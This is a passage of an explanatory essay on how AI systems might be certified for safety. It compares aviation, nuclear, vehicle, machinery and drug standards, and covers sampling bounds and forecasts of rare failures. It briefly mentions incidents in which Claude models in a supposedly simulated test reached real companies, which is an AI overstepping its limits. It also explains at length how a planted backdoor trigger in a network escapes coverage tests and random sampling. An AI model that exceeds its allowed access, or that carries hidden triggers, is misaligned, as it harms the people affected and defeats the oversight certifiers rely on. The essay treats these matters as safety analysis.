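A compact proof deals with untried inputs by converting an explanation of a network into a bound that holds for every input in a stated set. Gross and colleagues did this for their small Transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The basic idea is to split the network's output f(x) into the part that the explanation predicts, e(x), and whatever is left over, r(x):

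f(x) = e(x) + r(x)

If e(x) never exceeds E and r(x) never exceeds R, then f(x) never exceeds E + R.

For the two-unit network, the explanation "it computes |x|" accounts for the whole output. E is 1 and R is 0, so the output is at most 1, as the specification requires. In the altered network, the same explanation was right in all 201 tests, but it omits the term 2000t. Since t can reach 0.001, R is 2 and the proven limit rises to 3, which is too high to guarantee that the output stays below 1.5. A certifier would therefore know that the explanation is not good enough, even without finding the trigger.

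A drawback is that harmless leftovers also weaken the guarantee. A network chooses the right answer when that answer's score exceeds the others, and the gap between it and the next highest score is the margin. Suppose an explanation guarantees a margin of 1, and four leftover parts can each reduce it by up to 0.2. The margin is then at least 0.2, so the answer is certain to be right. With six such parts, the worst case is −0.2, and the proof guarantees nothing. If the six errors had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.5, but a proof must cover the case where they all reduce the margin.

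This is why the shortest proof for Gross and colleagues' networks guaranteed much lower accuracy than the networks had. A more complete explanation would improve the bound by making the leftovers smaller. A longer proof can also improve it by checking how the leftovers combine. In the extreme case, the proof runs the network on every input, which requires no understanding. A good bound is therefore evidence of understanding only if the proof is much shorter than one that runs every input.

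A later project shows how this can expose a weak explanation. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied small networks trained to combine two ways of rearranging five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues could not derive any useful bound on accuracy from previously published explanations of such networks alone. With their own, more complete explanation, they obtained a proof that runs three times as fast as trying every pair and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof's estimates are too loose.

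An attribution graph can't yet support a proof of this kind for a large model, because it holds for a single prompt and nobody has established a limit on how large its error terms could become on other prompts.

### Forecasting a model before training

Someone who has to judge a proposed system, as the new department in Sanders and Casar's bill would, has no weights to inspect. What developers can forecast well at this stage is the average error, or loss. For each token of a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. Experiments with models of many sizes show that it falls smoothly as the amount of computation C used in training grows, roughly as

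L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where a, b and c are numbers that developers estimate from small models. Suppose c is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.5. If a hundred times as much computation lowers it to 2.1, the formula predicts 1.9 after another hundredfold increase and 1.8 after a third. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

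Particular abilities are harder to forecast. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right with independent probability p, so it succeeds with probability p^10. A small model with p = 0.4 succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so it seems unable to do the task. The success rate rises to 11% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95, so a steady improvement in p looks like the sudden appearance of an ability. Developers who measure p in small models can anticipate this, and OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But it also reported that on one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

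Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models of the same design from different random starting values. On some tasks, the models split into two groups, those that learned the task and those that did not. For such tasks, developers can at best forecast the probability that a model will have the ability.

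Some internal structure recurs across models. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar steps behind the Dallas answer in Claude Haiku and in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and saw a regular pattern, in which a small network has a single neuron for cars and a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. Developers could reasonably expect to find the same structure in the next model they train.

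Forecasts of quantities are less reliable, even for something as crude as the number of neurons a model needs for each token. Inneratom-ai's results for four families of models imply quite different growth rates:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Rise in neurons needed per token | Average rise for each doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 20.5-fold | 58% |
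| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 1.4-fold | 18% |

A company that used the Gemma trend to forecast a Granite model would be far off. The trend within one model family might be more reliable, but nobody has tested that by publishing a forecast before training.

Exact activations can't be forecast before training for a more basic reason. Swapping the two units in the two-unit network, along with their weights, swaps their states but doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,567 such equivalent arrangements, and the random starting values influence which one training produces. With fixed starting values and perfectly repeatable arithmetic, the outcome would be determined in advance, but the only known way to find it is to run the training.

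*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that anticipating every step of a system is impractical and may not be desirable, since people also want AI to produce things they could not have produced themselves. It proposes forecasting where a system will succeed instead. In its example, six self-driving systems all have an average success rate of 62.5%. One system's results depend mainly on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, while two show no simple pattern. A certifier could restrict the first system to roads where it does well and forbid the second to drive in fog, but could not tell from the average which journeys to allow for the two without a pattern.

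## What safety certification requires in aviation, nuclear power, vehicles and medicine

Certifiers have approved aircraft, reactors, factory equipment and drugs without a forecast of everything that would happen inside them. But they require some knowledge of what happens inside, and the amount varies widely. Makers of flight-control software must account for every line of code, while a company can sell a drug even if nobody knows how it works.

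### Aircraft and the billion-hour target

The manufacturer of a large aeroplane has to list the ways in which its systems can fail and show how likely each failure is. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains in a summary of the European rules. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of the total:

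10^−7 / 100 = 10^−9 per hour

The billion-hour target therefore applies to each dangerous failure separately, and the aircraft as a whole may do worse.

Under the US rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if that failure is very unlikely. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. In its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration also told them to assume further failures on the same flight unless the combination was extremely improbable.

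Aircraft therefore carry backups, but a backup may itself have failed without anyone noticing. Suppose a main computer and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other. If the crew tests the backup before every two-hour flight, the chance that it is broken at any moment in flight averages 0.00001. The aircraft then loses both computers about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. If mechanics test the backup only every 1,000 hours, the average chance that it is broken rises to 0.005, and the aircraft loses both computers once in 20 million hours, fifty times the permitted rate. For this reason, the US rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or else to minimize how long they stay hidden.

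Certifiers therefore require some internal states to be known, such as whether the backup works. Engineers choose these states because a hazard depends on them, and the crew checks them by testing. Nobody has to predict the other values in the backup's memory.

The certificate also sets operating conditions, including limits on weight, speed and altitude. Pilots may fly into icing only if the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft can do so safely.

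### DO-178C and traceability

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot give it a failure rate in the way they can for a pump. A programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong inputs arrive. DO-178C, the software standard that US and European aviation regulators accept, deals with this by prescribing how thoroughly a manufacturer must work. The amount of work depends on the worst thing a fault in the software could do:

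| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | The separate effect of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount of the code |

Much of this work consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. Engineers write down what the software has to do, break it into more detailed requirements, and record which lines of code and which tests belong to each. One requirement might be to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can follow the record from that requirement to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, and would notice if the line were missing. The reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the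 requirement it serves, and a line that serves none has to be explained or removed.

The record describes the program's instructions and their purpose in detail, but it does not contain the altitude that the program will compare with 500 on a future flight.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from aircraft and equipment manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that what a neural network is supposed to do emerges from its training data instead of from written requirements. People can't interpret individual weights, so nobody can link a requirement to the weights that implement it.

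### Eleven tests for 1,024 combinations

The strictest testing rule in DO-178C, which applies to level A software, is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a simple yes-or-no test such as "the wheels are on the ground". A decision combines conditions with words like "and" and "or". Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, write that tests must show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome of its decision. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that many developers they surveyed considered the cost of MC/DC exorbitant.

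Suppose the software may reverse an engine's thrust only if ten conditions are all true. Ten conditions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, but the engineers can satisfy the rule with eleven tests:

- In one test all ten conditions are true, and the software should reverse the thrust.
- In each of the other ten tests, a different condition is false while the rest stay true, and the software should do nothing.

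Each of the other ten tests differs from the first in only one condition, so comparing it with the first shows the effect of that condition. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, according to LDRA, which sells testing tools. If a programmer had written "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, the thrust would still reverse when only the first was false, and that test would fail.

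The other 1,013 combinations are untested. Certifiers accept this because engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then use a tool to check which parts of the code the tests exercised. Any unexercised code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that nobody asked for.

Measuring code coverage would expose the hidden trigger from the altered two-unit network if it were written as ordinary code, such as "if x is within 0.001 of 0.6183, add 2". All 201 evenly spaced tests would still give the correct output. But none would make the condition true, so the coverage tool would flag the line and an engineer would ask what it was for.

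### Why coverage says little about a neural network

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network's code. Every input passes through the same arithmetic and so exercises all of the code.

A program for the two-unit network might keep the weights in a table and run the same loop for each unit. The loop multiplies, adds, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Its only real decision is whether the result is negative. For x = 0.4, the result is negative for h2 but not for h1, so this one test covers both outcomes and satisfies MC/DC. The altered network can run on the same code with a larger table. The same test still gives full coverage, even though the trigger unit t stays at zero, because the tool measures coverage of the code and the trigger is in the weights.

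Engineers could count units instead of lines, and require every unit to be positive in at least one test and zero in another. Researchers have proposed measures of this sort, and one of them would have revealed the small trigger, since none of the 201 tests switched t on. But in a large network, every unit might be active in thousands of harmless texts while the danger lies in a rare combination of units. For small networks like those in the aircraft collision-avoidance prototype, engineers could use proofs instead. A supplement to DO-178C already allows manufacturers of ordinary software to replace some tests with formal verification.

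### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have long required designers to show that a plant can withstand specified accidents, called design-basis accidents. In the United States, one of these is a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes that hold the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

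Designers need a calculation showing, with enough allowance for uncertainty, that no tube will get too hot if a pipe breaks. They can do this without knowing when a pipe will break or how hot a particular tube will be at that moment, but they have to understand the physics of boiling water, heat and metal very well. The result is a limit on internal states, much like the limit on h1 + h2 in the two-unit network.

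The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to work even if any one component fails. Several failures with the same cause count as one. So if two emergency pumps depend on the same power cable, designers have to assume that a fault in the cable stops both.

Probabilistic risk assessment covers accidents beyond the standard list. Analysts begin with an event such as a broken pipe, follow each path from it to damage, and multiply the probabilities along it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first to do this for complete nuclear plants. The commission later adopted a benchmark of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

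Shared causes can account for most of the risk that a system and its backup fail together. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If mechanics sometimes fill both with the wrong oil, and this disables the pair once in 1,000 attempts, both fail about once in 900 attempts, or 11 times as often. Two copies of a neural network have the same weights and fail on the same inputs, so a second copy protects against a broken chip but not against a hidden trigger.

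The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island became worse because operators didn't know that one valve was open. The relief valve had stuck, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. US regulators afterwards required plants to show operators the actual position of such valves during operation, but this rule didn't require designers to predict the position of every valve years ahead.

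### Industrial machines

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a device that stops a press when someone reaches into it. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of tolerated failure rates:

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when called on | In frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
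| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

If the delivery robot's makers assigned its emergency brake to level 2, the brake's electronics would need a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours. The limit for the strictest level is close to the aviation target. As in aviation, these rates apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard recommends techniques for each level.

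One table of techniques in the standard lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation at level 1 and "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, though people sometimes read it as a ban on neural networks. A company can also use a technique marked "not recommended" if it justifies the choice to the assessor.

IEC 61508 lists simplicity and "predictability of behaviour" among the desirable properties of software architecture. At the higher safety integrity levels, it recommends that programmers avoid, among other things, creating new objects in memory while the program runs, and that they limit the use of functions that call themselves. A reviewer can then work out upper bounds on a program's memory use and running time, whatever data it receives.

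### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to electronics in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how hard the accident would be for the driver to prevent. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the highest rating on all three, which puts it at level D, the strictest. If the situation were one step rarer, the level would drop to C. The target at level D is less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

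ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a part or program fails to do what its designers intended. A driver-assistance system can also cause an accident when every part works as designed, for instance because its camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such cases. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make known hazardous situations acceptably safe by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They must also search for unknown ones and provide evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Developers who apply the standard therefore accept that some hazardous situations will stay unknown.

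How low the remaining risk should be depends partly on public opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby report that American drivers have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about one in four million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be unacceptable, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a "disaster". They write that a widely accepted goal is for driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. That is one fatal accident in 400 million to 4 billion hours, which is roughly the aviation target, although cars also have to cope with cyclists and roadworks.

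### Medicines

Drug regulators require the least knowledge of how a product works. Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The company also has to show what the drug consists of, how each batch is made to the same standard, and what the drug does in animals. It doesn't have to explain why the drug works in people. In the labelling for doctors, the Food and Drug Administration requires the company to summarise what is known about the mechanism, and to state when the mechanism is unknown.

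Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still do not agree on how it steadies mood. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane discovered only in 1971 that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients receive the drug, so the groups are alike on average and a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the drug. The approval then applies to particular illnesses, doses and groups of patients, much as a machine's certificate applies to stated operating conditions. Trials with a few thousand people can easily miss a rare side effect, so regulators continue to collect reports after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after it had been on the market for five years, because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks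 and strokes.

Medicines therefore show that regulators can approve a product without understanding its inner workings, but they are a poor model for certifying AI. Future patients mostly resemble those in the trial, whereas chatbot users write prompts that no tester has tried, sometimes to make the system fail. An AI model, unlike a drug, could also contain a hidden trigger that someone planted to stay inactive throughout testing. Every copy of the model would respond to that trigger in the same way, while a drug that harms one patient may leave others unaffected. Patients also accept side effects in exchange for treatment of an illness that may be worse, but a pedestrian gets no such benefit from a passing delivery robot.

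### The case for near-complete understanding

Traditional safety engineering provides the best support for the demand to know internal states. Bloomfield and Rushby call its approach the dependability perspective and describe its central principle as "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, its hazards, how the engineers have dealt with them, and how anyone can be sure of this. The approach exists partly because testing alone would take far too long to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

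Bezzecchi and colleagues write that current aviation standards assume explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace and check with deterministic tests. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, writes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and is safe in all its functions. It concludes that AI needs different arguments because the methods used to develop it are very different from those in the conventional standards.

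But understanding a system in this sense is different from predicting its states. Suppose an autopilot holds altitude with the rule

c = 0.02 × (target altitude − actual altitude)

where c is the change in the nose angle in degrees, the altitudes are in feet, and the software cuts c off at −10 and 10. An aircraft that is 100 feet too low raises its nose by 2 degrees. An engineer who reads the rule knows that the autopilot always steers towards the target and never changes the angle by more than 10 degrees. The engineer has no idea what c will be over the Atlantic next Thursday, because that depends on the wind.

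Determinism doesn't require such predictions either. A language model is deterministic if its server adds numbers in a fixed order, even though nobody has worked out its internal state for the vast majority of prompts.

Traditional engineers also limit how much they have to understand by separating the parts that prevent hazards from everything else and keeping those parts small. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that requirements should describe what a system has to do in the world, not how it will do it. Safety should then depend only on the defined behaviour of the critical parts and on the structure that keeps other parts from interfering. For example, an aircraft's entertainment system can be in any state if it cannot affect the flight controls.

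In another way, near-complete understanding requires more than prediction does. The certifier's imaginary book of states could not serve as an assurance case, because it doesn't explain why the robot is safe.

Large neural networks do not meet Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. The two consider near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's weights by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can intervene, at least some of them built and checked in the traditional way.

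Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers claim some safety for the network itself based on its training, analysis and tests. Both are necessary in practice, because a system that guards a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which is hard to do without another neural network. They therefore envisage layers, in which simpler guards monitor the guards that use some AI.

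The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and it says the label "AI" doesn't justify a lower level of control or understanding. This is a strong objection to flying with networks that nobody can explain, but it doesn't require internal states to be known in advance, because people can track how a system processes its inputs without having predicted the result for each one.

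### How aviation rules are changing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) no longer expects complete written requirements for learned systems. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that fully describing the behaviour of such systems through requirements may be difficult. It looks instead for evidence that the system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", meaning its stated operating conditions.

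The evidence covers the finished network and how its developers made it. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA's guidance requires developers to check that the training data represent the conditions of use, and to test the network on separate data. They must also give a numerical limit on how much worse it might perform on new inputs. If they move the network to different hardware, they must work out which evidence still applies.

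EASA also requires explanations. Developers and certifiers need enough insight to justify the network's behaviour, while pilots need enough to know when to rely on it. Where full insight into a model's internal logic may be out of reach, certifiers can accept this under the guidance if the manufacturer adds safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

EASA has said that at first it will exclude learned components from the two highest assurance levels, where a fault could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will also accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service. It does not lower its requirements for a network that is a small part of a larger system.

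The FAA started with individual projects instead of general rules. One of the first was a small network from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests a good cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the network belongs to level D. Collins described the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that it complied with the existing rules. The FAA's first approvals will likewise cover only networks that do not learn while in use.

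In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has listed what it wants them to specify for a trained network, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Manufacturers can measure all of these without interpreting the network's activations.

Most of the new aviation rules are not yet in force. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal will fit into the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. The public could comment on the first until March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to *EASA Prepares for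 More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) also released further draft guidance for systems that operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present.

American and European manufacturers would prefer a single standard, and a joint committee has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. It was due in mid-2026. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They also report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. That is a reasonable worry, since a careful process can still produce a network with a hidden flaw.

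### New standards for vehicles and machinery

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data are good enough to meet them, and monitor the component's performance on the road. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses to publish guidance before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

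For industrial systems, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024. It sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them:

- Engineers can develop and review some AI entirely under the existing standards.
- Other AI does not fully fit, but engineers can find additional methods that make up for the difference.
- For the rest, no known set of methods is sufficient.

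An engineer could put the two-unit network in the first group, since a reviewer can check all of it by hand. A large model that controls a machine directly might belong in the last group. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 project aims to develop the report into a technical specification, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. This would give assessors much more detail than IEC 61508, which had only a short table entry on one use of AI.

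### "Reasonably foreseeable" risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act limits what developers of high-risk AI systems must know in advance. Systems are high-risk if they could seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, they include AI safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes the duty to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" when such a system is used for its intended purpose. The same article also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

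The delivery robot's makers can foresee a wet floor, a worker crouching to tie a shoelace, or a worker misusing the robot by riding on it for fun. They would have to consider all of these, but they wouldn't have to list every arrangement of people and boxes in the hall, let alone the activations that each would produce.

A type of risk is much easier to foresee than an instance of it. Perhaps no one could guess that a particular network misbehaves on the input 0.6183, but developers now know that someone can plant a trigger by tampering with training data. The Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against such tampering where appropriate. Developers therefore cannot dismiss triggers as unforeseeable merely because they don't know which input sets one off.

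"Reasonably" leaves room for dispute, and it covers more as experience accumulates. Before 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect a supposedly simulated cybersecurity test to reach real companies over the internet. That argument would be hard to defend after the four incidents with Claude models. Better tools could have the same effect. If inspecting a network for planted triggers became routine, a company that skipped the inspection would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

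EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so aircraft manufacturers will meet those requirements indirectly, through aviation law. The requirements are still changing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026 to a simplification of some of the Act's rules.

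## Certifying a system whose states are not all known

The most direct way to show that an AI system's dangerous failures are rare enough is to run the system many times and count them. Testers can do this without knowing any of its activations.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. Testers pick n situations at random from those that arise in use and try the system in each. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is

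(1 − p)^n

Testers who see no failure can reject any value of p that would have made a clean run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n.

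The 95% describes the method, not any particular system. Testers who apply the rule to many systems will set the limit too low for at most about one in 20 of them. But if most of the systems they test are bad, far more than one in 20 of those that pass may be bad.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million demands takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A company can run a chatbot on that many prompts within days, but somebody has to judge the replies. At one reply a minute, that would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. If another model does the judging and misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

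The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far stricter. Supporting it would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued from figures of this kind in 1993 that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Engineers also cannot extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix faults, because software this reliable fails too seldom to show a trend.

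Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. Showing by tests that they hardly ever fail together would take about as long as testing the combined system. Independence can't safely be assumed either, because John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found in the 1980s that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

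The argument also applies to neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. It doesn't rule out more modest targets, but these may not be enough for a popular service. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in a million requests fails 1,000 times a day.

The same arithmetic limits what developers could show with Turner's prediction test. Suppose examiners set 300 prompts and the developers' predictions are right for all of them. This supports an error rate below 1% on prompts of the same kind. If the system receives a million such prompts a day, the developers could still be wrong about nearly 10,000 of them each day.

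Another limit is that a system's failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. If testers try the altered two-unit network on 1,000 random inputs and miss the trigger, they will put the failure rate below 0.3%. That is correct for random inputs, since only about 0.056% of them produce a forbidden output. But anyone who knows the trigger can make the network fail every time by entering 0.6183.

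### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposed a way to certify a system by sampling. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developers then have to show that the failure rate stays below the limit, which doesn't require access to weights or activations.

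For a car's emergency braking system, the method works as follows:

1. The developers take a picture in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian, and make many disturbed copies of it.
2. For each copy, they record the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
3. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, they try a mathematical transformation that may give them that shape.
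4. They use the fitted curve to calculate how likely a wrong score is to cross a chosen threshold.
5. They repeat this for other random pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The fitted curve lets developers estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. Suppose the wrong scores of 1,000 copies average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts only about one score in a billion beyond it. Counting 1,000 trials without a failure would only support an upper limit of 0.3%. The much lower estimate depends entirely on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, which 1,000 samples cannot confirm.

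Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which estimates for small aircraft networks came within 1% of exact calculations. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for fairly common failures, but little evidence that they are accurate enough for a target of one in a billion, because an error of 1% is ten million times as large as that target.

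The margin for sampling error is also a problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray. With n pictures, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than m with a probability of at most

exp(−2nm²)

For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n must be about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures. Simply counting trials without a failure would require only about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. They present the braking system as a proof of concept, and certifying a real system remains future work.

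Such a certificate holds only if the stated disturbances match those on the road, the scores have the required distribution and the sample is representative. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations. Language models' scores often fail the check in step 3 when the disturbances are typing errors, so the developers get no formal guarantee. The estimates can still be good. In one exhaustive check, a model's true reliability was 94.61% and the estimate was 94.44%. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system, which could happen with a hidden trigger.

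One advantage of the proposal is that somebody must openly choose an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. Anyone can then repeat the test against the same rate, including after the system is updated.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Developers can learn more from a limited number of trials if they record how close the system came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) did this for language models by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that the model would give a particular kind of harmful reply. This probability can be well above zero even if the model never gives such a reply in testing. They then studied how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

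Suppose the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10^−2 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 among 100,000. A company that tested only 1,000 prompts would have seen nothing wrong, but could forecast that some user would soon find a prompt that works one time in ten.

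Jones and colleagues could forecast whether several behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemistry or taking actions to gain power, would appear among up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method is valuable for failures that become steadily more likely towards the edge of ordinary use, but a failure set off by a trigger does not show this gradual increase. In the altered two-unit network, ordinary outputs rise towards 1 as x approaches either end of its range, and no one could predict an output of 2.6183 from that pattern.

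In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models choose a particular rare token. The models had at most four layers, so they could run each one more than four billion times to find the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton then tested methods limited to about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once in that many runs.

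One method fits a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare region. The other, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for having looked there. In the altered two-unit network, a tester might concentrate on inputs between 0.60 and 0.64, which make up 2% of the range. About 2.8% of these violate the specification. The rate over the whole range is therefore

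0.02 × 0.028 = 0.00056

or 0.056%, provided there are no violations elsewhere. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extending a distribution. This is a reason for caution about Levy and Perl's fitted curve, which also depends on extending a distribution.

Wu and Hilton's methods use information from inside the network, for example to choose changes to an input that make the rare output more likely. This information can make a failure rate easier to estimate, even if nobody can predict the state that a given prompt will produce.

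### Judging each action when it arises

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, calls tests done before an AI is used "spot checks". In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he proposes that, just before an AI takes each action, a guard estimate an upper limit on the probability that the action violates a safety specification, and block the action if that limit is too high. Developers would not have to foresee every situation, because the guard would check each one as it came up.

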